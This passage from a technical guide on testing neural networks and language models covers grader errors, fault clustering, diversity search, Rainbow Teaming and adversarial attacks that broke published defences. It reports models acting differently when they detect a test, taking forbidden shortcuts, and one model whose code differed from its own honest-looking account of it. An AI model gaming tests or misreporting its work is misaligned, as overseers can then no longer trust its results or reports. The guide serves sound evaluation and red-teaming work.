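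Dola and colleagues applied their filter to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that solves for inputs meeting a coverage criterion. Across eight classifiers, the filter rejected 42% of the tests on average, including every test from DeepConcolic.

They also found that coverage criteria don't distinguish valid tests from invalid ones. An ordinary program usually handles invalid input in separate error code, so it adds no coverage elsewhere. A neural network processes valid and invalid inputs with the same neurons, so invalid inputs can raise its coverage. On LeNet-1, DeepXplore's first 100 valid tests covered 69.2% of neurons, and adding its first 100 invalid tests raised this to 80.8%. Maximizing coverage therefore doesn't steer a generator away from invalid inputs, which fits with Harel-Canada and colleagues' finding that raising neuron coverage can make images less natural.

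Across all the tools, classifiers and four coverage criteria, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. This figure is somewhat inflated because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests. Without DeepConcolic, the share is about 60%, including a few ties at zero. That is still much higher than it would be if the criteria favoured valid tests.

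The 42% figure depends on the filter. When Dola and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different generative model, PixelCNN++, it rejected all of DLFuzz's digit tests. The VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of those tests on three classifiers and less than 1% on the fourth. In Riccio and Tonella's study, people recognised a digit in every DLFuzz image on which they agreed.

Riccio and Tonella compared both VAE filters with their human judges and found 78% agreement, which they call a good match. But a filter that accepted every image would have agreed with the judges about 88% of the time, because so few images were invalid. Of the 95 images the judges found invalid, Dola and colleagues' filter caught 40 and SelfOracle caught 29.

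Dola and colleagues' filter performed particularly poorly on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. It accepted all 18 images that people rejected and only 10 of the 75 that people accepted. Riccio and Tonella explain that the training digits all have a completely black background, so faint background noise that people barely notice can make the filter classify an image as unlike the training data.

This kind of filter measures how closely an image resembles the training data, so it can reject meaningful images and accept meaningless ones. If night scenes make up 1% of a car maker's training pictures, a filter set to reject 1% of ordinary pictures could reject every night scene. The steering network was trained on few of those scenes, so the filter might hide the most important faults. Similarly, people recognised a digit in 46 of DeepJanus's 76 house-number images, which were black-and-white outlines,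 but Dola and colleagues' filter rejected them all. On ImageNet, where the training pictures are very varied, both filters accepted every generated image, including some that people saw as a jumble of parts.

Dola and colleagues also built the filter into the search by adding the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective. From the same seeds, this produced 5.6 times as many valid digit tests and 1.6 times as many valid house-number tests as before. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But the same VAE decided which tests were valid, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have agreed. Because filters and people often disagree, a tester would do better to use a filter to choose which images people check first than to delete images unseen.

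### Graders that misread replies

No filter on the inputs will catch a mistake in the oracle. When the oracle is a grader reading a language model's replies, even a small error rate can bury the true violations. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tests, 20 of which are true violations, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- True violations flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False alarms: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

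The grader classifies 99% of the tests correctly, but only 18 of the roughly 118 violations it reports (15%) are real.

Having another grader check the flagged replies can help a lot. If its error rates are the same as the first grader's and its mistakes are unrelated, it will confirm about 16 of the 18 true violations and only one of the 100 false alarms. But two language models may well misread the same reply for the same reason, and asking one model twice helps even less. Here it would be better for a person to read all 118 replies.

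In real use, violations can be rarer still. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used language-model graders to measure 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. For one kind, which they call calculator hacking, the grader flagged 35 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. A grader with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 1,000 of every 100,000 by mistake. Because this grader flagged only 35, its false-alarm rate for calculator hacking can't be much above 0.035%, so graders for a specific behaviour can raise far fewer false alarms than the one in the example.

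Tests found by searching for high grader scores can include a smaller share of true violations than random tests do. Suppose a shop's assistant must never disclose a customer's address, and the grader sometimes mistakes the shop's own address for a customer's. Any message that gets the assistant to state the shop's address will then score highly, and the search will produce more like it.

Suppose the search makes ten variants of each of the 118 flagged tests. Getting the assistant to leak a real address is difficult, so perhaps only half of the variants of a true violation do so and get flagged. Getting it to state the shop's address is easy, so perhaps 90% of the variants of a false alarm are also false alarms. The search now has 90 true violations and 900 false ones, so the true share has fallen from 15% to 9%, though with other numbers it could have risen. A tester can estimate the true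 share by having people check a random sample of the flagged tests after each round.

People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true violation as a grader error. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on programming tasks that offer an obvious way to cheat. The grader flagged some solutions that looked honest from the model's own account, and at first this seemed to be a bug in the grader. But the code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and the differences changed what the solution did. A person checking an agent's work therefore needs to read the work itself as well as the agent's account of it.

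### Scenarios that look like tests

An agent scenario can satisfy the allowed set, the relation and the grader, and still give a misleading result because the model recognises it as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, notes that a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

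Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases.

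The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. A tester who saw only the test results would have overestimated how often these models ignore warnings. However, the test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

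For Fable 5.2, the effect went the other way. In one scenario, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. In the same scenario, the line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative.

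*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a weaker effect from Knecht and others, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. This fits the Fable 5.1 result but not the Fable 5.2 result, so the effect may depend on the model. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and others trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Testers could check a violation this way, but only if they have access to the model's internals.

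Developers' own reports suggest that the problem is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published account of the model's testing. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal states concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, this doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much, which a tester needs to know to correct the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

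The most direct remedy is to build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The new model judged these to be tests about as rarely as it did real traffic, and much less often than it did traditional tests. Anthropic also bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

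A real conversation can become artificial once a test continues it. According to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal to a model that it is being tested, and that a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Poor simulation can also distort results directly. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, about a twentieth of the actual rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

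A tester without real conversations can run the scenario twice, once with a line saying that it is a test and once without. A large difference in the results shows that they depend on whether the scenario looks like a test. A small difference is less informative, because the model may have detected the test both times.

### Inputs that nobody would meet

Some violations pass all these checks but need an input that no ordinary user would ever send. Testers disagree about whether those are faults.

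Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-level changes more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because cameras rarely produce such patterns unless they malfunction. Dola and colleagues worry that developers who have to sort through many meaningless failures may stop using the tool.

Evidence also suggests that provoked failures are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Williams and colleagues tried to predict whether misbehaviours would become more or less common from one GPT-5-series model to the next. In 13 cases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them. Prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave did so in 7, about the number expected by chance. After stress-testing Anthropic's Claude 4 models, OpenAI similarly cautioned against treating the results as directly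 representative of real-world misbehaviour.

Others reply that someone may produce the unlikely input on purpose. If a pattern of pixels gets a banned picture past a website's filter, people who want to post the picture will add the pattern, even though no camera would produce it by accident.

An unlikely input may also reveal that the model has learned a wrong rule. Suppose a search finds a 20-year-old loan applicant with 30 years of employment, and the model's decision changes with the applicant's sex. No such person exists, but the model has used sex to decide and may do the same with real applicants. OpenAI reports some support for this view. It built adversarial tests from failures it had observed in a long-running agent, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But those tests started from real incidents, so the result provides little evidence about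 inputs generated by a search.

Much of this disagreement is about the allowed set. If attackers can reach the model, the allowed set should include anything they can send. If they can't, it should include only what users might plausibly send, which excludes the 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The tester can check the argument about wrong rules by searching again among realistic applicants. If a 20-year-old who has worked for two years also gets a different decision depending on sex, the impossible applicant pointed to a real fault. Until the tester finds such a case, the impossible applicant justifies searching further but not reporting a fault.

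### A checking procedure

A tester can check a reported violation in four steps.

1. Reproduce it. Save the input in the form a user would send, in case rounding undoes a very small change, then load it again and rerun both the model and the oracle. A language model may reply differently each time, so run it 20 times, for example, and record how many replies break the rule.
2. Minimise it. Undo the changes one at a time and keep only those that the violation needs. In a conversation, this means deleting messages. Check after each deletion that the same rule is still being broken.
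3. Have people judge it blind. Mix the violations with unaltered seeds and with tests that the model passed, and hide the model's output and the expected label.
4. Test nearby inputs to see whether the violation depends on one exact value or wording.

Minimising the change to a seed makes the cause of a violation easier to see. In the example network, one step of gradient search took seed c from (0.65, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.60). Undoing the change to x2 gives (0.55, 0.50), which is also in class B, so the violation doesn't need that change. Then x1 can go back up as far as 0.60, where s is exactly 0 and the class is still B. Lowering x1 by 0.05 is therefore enough to cause the violation.

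In blind judging, "Which digit is this, if any?" is a better question than "Is this still a 5?", which suggests the answer. Riccio and Tonella also included an image with an obvious answer in each survey and accepted responses only from people who got it right. They left out disagreements, which is less worth copying because an image that two people read differently is probably ambiguous, and that is worth reporting. For a language model, one person can judge whether the scenario could arise in real use without seeing the reply. Another can compare the reply with the rule without seeing the grader's score.

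If there are too many reported violations to judge them all, a random sample is enough to estimate what share are real. If 15 in a sample of 100 are real, the true share is between about 9% and 23%, with 95% confidence. This sample doesn't include violations that the grader missed. In the example with 10,000 tests, the grader passed 9,882, and only 2 of those were true violations, so a random sample of a few hundred passed tests would almost certainly contain neither.

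The tester should check inputs near the original violation as well as near the minimised one. Every point within 0.05 of (0.55, 0.60) on both inputs is in class B, so that violation doesn't depend on a rounding error. Around the minimised point (0.60, 0.50), only half of the nearby points are in class B, because minimising moves a violation towards the boundary. For an agent, the equivalent is to change names, file paths and the order of events while keeping the conflict that the scenario is meant to test. If the agent misbehaves only when a file has one particular name, the tester should look into that name before drawing conclusions about the agent's conduct. If it misbehaves under nearly all the variations, the problem is broader, although the failures usually count as one fault.

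## Finding different violations instead of the same one repeatedly

A search can return hundreds of violations that all pass these checks but come from a single fault. The loan model from earlier approves an application when income, savings and twice the sex code add up to at least 12. Changing the sex code changes the decision for 21 combinations of income and savings, each of which can occur with 11 values for years at the current address, so there are 231 violating pairs. They all come from the weight on sex, and setting that weight to zero removes them.

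Now suppose the model has a second fault that subtracts 4 points from applicants with sex code 1 who have spent 0 years at their address. For these new arrivals, sex code 1 now lowers the score by 2 points overall, so the decision changes when income and savings add up to 12 or 13, which happens in 17 combinations. The model has 227 violations in total, 17 among new arrivals and 210 among everyone else.

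A search that keeps only violating applicants will probably miss the 17. Most one-unit changes to a violating applicant produce another violation of the same kind. To reach the new arrivals in steps that small, the search would have to pass through an applicant for whom the rule holds, and it discards those. It might report 200 violations that all come from one fault, while another search reports two violations, one from each fault. The first search would look a hundred times better by raw count. Wang and colleagues suspected that something similar explained ADAPT's lead over RobOT.

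### Grouping violations into faults

In ordinary software, a developer can fix a bug and rerun the failing tests. The tests that now pass were probably failing because of that bug. A neural network has no faulty line of code to fix, so testers have to estimate which failures share a cause.

One approximation is to cluster violations that look alike. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, did this for images that a classifier had mislabelled:

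1. Run each image through VGG-16, a network trained on millions of photographs, and record 512 numbers that describe its shapes and colours.
2. Add the correct label and the wrong label that the classifier gave.
3. Compress these 514 numbers into a shorter list that keeps similar images close together.
4. Treat each dense group of images as one fault, and set aside images that belong to no group.

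One digit classifier mislabelled 9,270 training and test images, which formed 85 clusters. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the number of clusters ranged from 85 to 187.

These numbers depend on the settings, such as the smallest group that counts as a cluster. The method also drops faults that have turned up only once or twice. On house numbers, it set aside 213 of the 3,009 mislabelled test images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept this because they care most about frequent faults, but a tester looking for rare and serious ones should inspect the images it set aside individually.

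Another option is to group violations by cause. The tester minimises each violation and groups those that need the same change. This works well when the change has a name, such as "the applicant's country" or "one deleted message", but badly for a pattern of pixels. It can also merge different faults. In the loan model, the first fault favours sex code 1 and the second favours code 0. Every minimised violation needs only a change of sex code, so the tester must also record which applicant was refused to tell the two faults apart.

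The closest equivalent to fixing a bug is to retrain the network on part of a group and see whether the rest of the group improves. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried this with the ten largest clusters on each of two photograph classifiers. They added 85% of a cluster to the training data and tested on the other 15%, all of which the original network had mislabelled. One retrained network labelled 69% of these images correctly on average, but only 30% of the images in other clusters. For the other network, the figures were about 65% and 28%. (The paper gives 66.64% for the first of these, but its ten listed values average 64.6%.)

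This supports the clusters, but not as sharply separated faults. Some of the 28% to 30% may also be ordinary variation, since a network trained twice on the same data makes somewhat different mistakes each time. Retraining a network without the extra images would have shown how much.

Retraining for every group takes a lot of compute, and repairing one fault can change others. Setting the weight on sex to zero in the loan model removes the 210 violations of the first fault. But new arrivals with code 1 now lose the full 4 points, so their violations rise from 17 to 30.

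### Keeping the best test of each kind

Grouping helps after a search, but a search can also aim for variety from the start. Quality-diversity methods look for a collection of tests that score highly and differ from each other. A common one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. Applied to testing, it works as follows:

1. Choose a few features that describe a test, such as how bold and how tilted a handwritten digit is.
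2. Divide each feature's range into intervals, so that their combinations form a grid of cells.
3. Run some initial tests and keep the one with the highest violation score in each cell.
4. Pick a filled cell at random and vary the test in it.
5. Run the new test and find its cell. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the test already there.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

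The main change from the basic search loop is that the search compares a test only with others in its own cell. It therefore keeps a near miss in an unexplored cell, even if it has already found violations elsewhere.

For the loan model with both faults, we can use income (0–4 or 5–10) and years at the address (0, 1–4 or 5–10) as the features, which gives six cells. The model refuses a total of 11 and approves 12, so we set the threshold at 11.5. The violation score v is the smaller of two distances: how far the higher of the two copies' totals is above 11.5, and how far the lower is below it. Each test in the table lists income, savings and years.

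| Step | Varied test | New test | Cell (income, years) | v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (5, 6, 5) | 5–10, 5–10 | 0.5 | Kept |
| 1 | (5, 6, 5) | (5, 6, 2) | 5–10, 1–4 | 0.5 | Kept |
| 2 | (5, 6, 2) | (4, 6, 2) | 0–4, 1–4 | 0.5 | Kept |
| 3 | (5, 6, 5) | (6, 6, 5) | 5–10, 5–10 | −0.5 | Discarded |
| 4 | (5, 6, 2) | (5, 6, 0) | 5–10, 0 | −0.5 | Kept |
| 5 | (5, 6, 0) | (5, 7, 0) | 5–10, 0 | 0.5 | Replaces (5, 6, 0) |

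The tests in steps 3 and 4 both obey the rule and have the same score. The search discards the step 3 test because its cell already holds a violation, and keeps the step 4 test because its cell is empty. One more change then exposes the second fault.

The grid now holds four violations but only two faults, so the number of filled cells is not a count of faults either. The result also depends on which features define the grid. If we had used income and savings, (5, 6, 0) would have fallen in the same cell as (5, 6, 5) and been discarded in favor of it, and the search could not have reached the second fault this way.

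### DeepHyperion on digits and driving

In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) applied MAP-Elites to a digit classifier and a simulated self-driving car. To choose features for the digits, three of them described 630 images and then looked for measurements that matched their descriptions. The number of light pixels matched boldness fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), and the gaps between strokes matched discontinuity very well (0.90). The team dropped smoothness because people often disagreed about it and no measurement matched it.

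DeepHyperion represents a digit as a set of curves and varies it by moving their control points. For driving, it changes the shape of the road, and the violation score depends on how far the car strays from the centre of its lane. The evaluation compared it with DeepJanus, which represents digits and roads in the same way and also rewards variety, and on digits with DLFuzz, which changes pixels. Each run lasted one hour for digits and ten hours for driving.

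| Average per run | DeepHyperion | DeepJanus | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled digits | 1,163 to 7,292 | 43 | 111 |
| Roads on which the car left its lane | 140 to 213 | 5.2 | – |

The ranges cover different pairs of features. For every pair, DeepHyperion also found violations in more cells than the other tools did.

A raw count of violations can mislead because many of them may fall in the same cell. In the driving tests, with the car's average lane position and the variation in its steering as features, DeepHyperion found 183 violations in about 53 cells. DeepJanus found about five, nearly all in different cells. DeepHyperion found 35 times as many violations but covered only about ten times as many cells. On digits, the 7,292 mislabelled images occupied at most 625 cells, an average of at least 11 per cell.

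Even ten times is a large advantage, but the comparison favours DeepHyperion because the cells are defined by the features it spreads its tests across. DeepJanus might have done better on features that neither tool used. Lane position is also a questionable feature here because the violation score measures nearly the same thing, so two cells may contain the same fault at different severities.

Some of the digits may not be real violations. All the seeds were fives, and the score rewards any image that the classifier doesn't label as a five. The search can vary a kept image repeatedly, and the procedure doesn't check that the result still shows a five.

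DeepHyperion also records the share of tests generated in each cell that were violations, which can help a developer find a cause. Zohdinasab and colleagues single out a cell only if this share exceeds 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 65%. At 95% confidence, four violations in four tests wouldn't be enough, because the interval starts at 51%, but eight in eight would be, because it starts at 68%.

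### Rainbow Teaming on questions

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapts MAP-Elites to text, which has no control points to move, by using a language model to rewrite prompts to fit particular cells. For a model that answers factual questions, the features might be the question's topic and length, with "short questions about geography" as one cell. The search picks a saved question and a different cell, and the language model rewrites the question to fit that cell. The system discards rewrites that are too similar to the original. The model under test answers the rest, and a judge compares each answer with the answer to the question already in the cell.

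If the search chooses the cell before rewriting a question, it can favour cells where it has found only weak tests, and it doesn't need a classifier to work out which cell the new question belongs in.

The judge picks the worse of two answers instead of scoring each one. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method because language models agree with people more often when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time, and because once a question has the top score on a fixed scale, no later question can beat it. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so the system repeats each comparison with the order swapped and takes a majority vote.

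In the question-answering experiment, the group compared this search with a baseline that wrote every question from scratch. The search did better on all three measures: how strongly the questions exposed errors, how many cells they filled and how varied they were. This supports building on earlier questions, but it doesn't show how much the grid contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the search with one that also reuses its questions but has no grid.

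### Does variety track faults better than neuron coverage?

Counting filled cells is another form of coverage, in which the units are kinds of input or behaviour chosen by a person instead of neurons. A developer who learns that the tests include no bold, left-leaning fives knows what to try next, whereas learning that neuron 4,017 stayed below 0.5 usually doesn't help with that. But a measure that is easy to understand isn't necessarily a good guide to faults.

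Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this without a grid. They drew random sets of 100 to 1,000 test images and counted how many of their fault clusters appeared in each set. They then checked whether sets with more faults also had higher diversity or higher coverage. Their main measure, geometric diversity, is

G = det(V · Vᵀ)

where each row of V holds the VGG-16 features of one image. G is the square of the volume that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. If the second image is (0.8, 0.6) instead, it is 0.36, and for two identical images it is 0. The measure needs neither the weights nor the outputs of the network under test.

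The table shows how often each measure had a positive and statistically significant correlation with the number of faults. There were 30 settings, which combined six pairs of network and dataset with five set sizes.

| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
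| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

The seven coverage criteria succeeded in 18 of 210 settings. If there were no relation, they would have succeeded in about five settings by chance, so coverage may be slightly related to faults.

Geometric diversity did much better, but on four of the six pairs its correlations with fault counts were only between 0.25 and 0.39, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Each correlation comes from 60 random sets, so chance alone should shift it by about 0.12 in either direction. Twenty such values are surprisingly close together and would normally spread much more widely, so the result needs to be repeated independently.

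The experiment also uses VGG-16 both to measure diversity and to define the faults, which could make the two agree. To check for one version of this problem, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images, including those classified correctly, and found that sets covering more of these clusters didn't contain more faults. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the result would hold if the faults were defined by another method. Some of the networks were also weak. Their LeNet-5 labelled 87.85% of digits correctly, compared with 98.81% for the one Tian and colleagues compressed.

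Geometric diversity and coverage had a significant positive correlation in only 13 of 175 settings. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' language-model experiments, in which varied sets of texts usually had higher coverage than repetitive ones. But those sets differed greatly in variety, because the repetitive ones were made by altering a few texts many times. Random samples of the same size from one test set differ much less. Coverage may therefore reflect only large differences in variety.

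### Choosing which inputs to label first

Testers often have more inputs than they can afford to label. A company might collect a million photographs from its users and pay people to label 5,000. To find the model's mistakes, it should start with the photographs the model is most likely to get wrong.

The simplest approach is to use the model's uncertainty. One score is 1 minus the highest probability. Another is DeepGini, which Feng and others proposed in 2020 and which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, these scores are 0.5 and 0.58. For 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, they are 0.1 and 0.185.

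Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared 39 ways of ordering inputs, repeating each experiment on 100 separately trained models. They measured the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If m of n inputs are mislabelled, and their positions in the ordering add up to P, then

APFD = 1 − P/(n·m) + 1/(2n)

With two mislabelled inputs among ten, the score is 90% if they come first and 10% if they come last. A random order averages 50%. The table gives some of the results. Its "corrupted" column adds digits with noise, blur and similar damage.

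| Ordering | Digits | Digits, corrupted | CIFAR-10 photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6% | 45.0% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Strong-activation coverage | 51.3% | 70.4% | 50.3% | 51.3% |
| Surprise, distance version | 92.5% | 69.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| 1 − top probability | 98.2% | 88.1% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 87.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |

The uncertainty scores were best in every column, and the simplest one did as well as DeepGini. Ordering the digits by uncertainty took one second, while ordering them by the distance version of surprise took more than 17 minutes.

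Neuron coverage did worse than chance on film reviews. Reversing its order would have scored 73.5%, as good as the uncertainty scores. The reviews that activated more neurons were mostly the ones the model got right, the opposite of what a tester who favours high coverage assumes.

This result fits the evidence on generated tests. The uncertainty scores measure roughly how close an input is to a change of label, as the violation score does in an adversarial search. Weiss and Tonella avoided adversarial images because an attack that stops just past the boundary leaves the model uncertain, so its images are easy to detect with these scores. In the original experiments, DeepGini had scored over 98% on such images, about ten points more than on the corrupted digits.

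Uncertainty was less helpful for choosing images to retrain on. With corrupted digits, retraining on randomly chosen images raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.5%, and choosing them by DeepGini's uncertainty score instead added another 0.9 points. With corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, DeepGini added 0.6 points over random choice.

Weiss and Tonella count every misclassified input as a separate fault, so an ordering can score well by putting 50 examples of the same mistake at the top. Ordering by uncertainty also can't find mistakes that the model makes confidently. A tester could cluster the most uncertain inputs, label a few from each cluster, and use part of the labelling budget on inputs chosen for variety alone.

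### Dividing the budget

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between searching around more seeds and searching longer around each one. On the digit network that Mądry and colleagues attacked, for example, a single run of 40 steps per seed found a violation at about 5.6% of seeds, while twenty runs of 100 steps per seed found one at 9.5%.

With 2,000 steps, the tester could therefore run the long search at one seed and expect 0.095 violations, or run the short search at 50 seeds and expect 2.8, about 30 times as many. The short search misses the seeds that fail only under a long search, but missing a seed matters little at this stage.

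Other evidence also favours breadth. In Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzing study, the rule that spread mutations more evenly found failures from far more seeds than TensorFuzz's rule. Li and colleagues lowered a seed's chance of selection each time the generator used it, and neuron coverage rose more in the later rounds than with random or cluster-based sampling. This is weaker support because they didn't measure faults. None of these results is a count of distinct faults, so they show that breadth finds violations at more seeds, but don't directly show that it finds more faults.

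A sensible plan is to begin broadly and then go deeper where it might reveal something new. With 100,000 steps, for example, a tester could:

1. Run 40 steps from each of 1,500 seeds, spread across as many cells as possible. This uses 60,000 steps.
2. Group the violations and check a few from each group.
3. Choose 20 cells that contain near misses but no violation, and give each one 20 runs of 100 steps. This uses the other 40,000.

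The evidence supports starting with a broad search, but the 60/40 split is a guess. A tester who needs to know about particular seeds, such as the approach to one dangerous junction, should use more of the budget to search those seeds in depth from the start.

The tester can use the Good-Turing estimate to decide when to stop the broad stage. The chance that the next violation starts a new group is roughly the number of groups with exactly one violation, divided by the total number of violations. If 200 violations form 12 groups and three of those groups have one member, the chance is about 3 in 200, or 1.5%. The estimate assumes that the violations are independent draws, so it suits short runs from random seeds better than a search that builds on its earlier results. A low figure means that continuing the same search will probably find few new groups, though different features or a different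 way of changing the inputs might still expose other faults.

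## What to conclude when a search finds nothing

When a search finds no violation, the allowed set may contain none, it may contain so few that the search missed them, or the search may be too weak to find violations that a better search would reach easily.

All three can happen in the example network. Around seed a, no change of up to 0.1 causes a violation. Around seed c, changes of up to 0.04 can cause one, but violations fill only about 0.26% of the allowed square, so 100 random tests would miss them all about 77% of the time. If the developer adds a step that rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.05, and the tester allows changes of up to 0.1, small changes around seed c no longer affect the score. The gradient there is then zero, so a gradient-based search that starts at c never moves, even though the violation at (0.55, 0.60) is still there.

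### How gradients mislead

Rounding makes the gradient zero. A tester can get around this by keeping the rounding when running the network but ignoring it when computing the gradient. At seed c this gives the usual slopes of 3 and −1, and one step leads to (0.55, 0.60). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the general version of this method, which works when the ignored step, like rounding, doesn't change its input much.

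Gradients can also be noisy, for example when a classifier randomly resizes each image before labelling it. Averaging the gradient over many random sizes fixes this.

Sometimes the computed gradient is unusable. For example, log(exp(y)) equals y, but exp(1,000) is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the program gets a useless result when y is 1,000. The gradient can also shrink too much over a long calculation. If each of 100 steps halves it, it ends at about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size.

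Even a correct gradient can lead a search away from a violation. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x1) to the example network's score changes the score by at most 0.001, but the slope for x1, which was 3, now swings between −7 and 13 over tiny distances. Wherever the slope is negative, a search around seed c that follows the gradient would raise x1 and move away from the violation. Comparing the scores of two points 0.02 apart still gives a slope between 2.9 and 3.1, so a search that uses only the outputs would do better here than one that uses the weights.

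### Defences that seemed to work

Researchers learned how common these problems are by re-examining published defences, which are changes to a model or its training meant to make the small-change rule hold more often. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and better searches broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two trained networks on violations, as Mądry and colleagues did, and their claims held up.

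Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 newer defences and broke all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The table shows some results from both studies. Accuracy is the share of images that the model still labelled correctly after the search. The rows aren't comparable because they use different images and different limits on how much the search could change them.

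| Year | Defence | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy, original search | Accuracy, better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Coding each pixel as a row of zeros and ones, plus training on violations | Flat | 80% | 30% |
| 2018 | Rebuilding images from patches of clean ones, and similar edits | Flat and noisy | Over 60% | 0% |
| 2018 | Random resizing and padding | Noisy | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | Redrawing images with a generative model | Lost in a long calculation | 46% | 9% |
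| 2020 | Keeping only the most active neurons in each layer, plus training on violations | Valid only over tiny distances | 50% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | Training with a different loss | Scores too far apart for the usual loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| 2020 | Combining many two-way classifiers | Numerically unstable | 57% | Under 5% |

The first defence, a pixel coding, reduced the accuracy under attack of a network trained on violations from about 50% to 30%. The developers had generated the training violations with a search that the coding disrupted, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

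The 2020 results are more worrying because, by then, nearly every new defence came with an evaluation that used attacks designed specifically for it. Tramèr and colleagues still broke the 13 defences they studied, and they needed no new techniques to do so. For the defence that kept only the most active neurons, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image and followed that average for 100 steps. They had chosen the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer from the results what share of all defences would fail. The results do show that competent developers can mistake a weak search's failure for evidence of a strong model, even when they are trying to avoid that error.

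Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing, because each defence needs a search adapted to it. AutoAttack, released the same year, has made weak searches less common, but its settings are fixed rather than adapted to each defence. In 2025, researchers found the same pattern in defences for language models.

### Checking the search

A tester can check a search by running it on cases where the right result is known. Most of the checks below come from Athalye and colleagues.

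| Check | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Take more steps | At least as many violations, eventually levelling off | If there are fewer, the search is getting stuck or has a bug. If the number is still rising, it needs more steps |
| Compare with a search that can't use the weights | The search with the weights does at least as well | The gradients are misleading |
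| Try 100,000 random changes per seed | No violations at seeds where the gradient search found none | The gradients are misleading, or the model's outputs are random |
| Remove the limit on changes | A violation at every seed | The search is failing |
| Plant a fault | The search finds it | The search can't be trusted to find faults of that kind |

For the first check, the search has to save every violation it encounters. If it tests only its final position, it can miss violations it passed through earlier.

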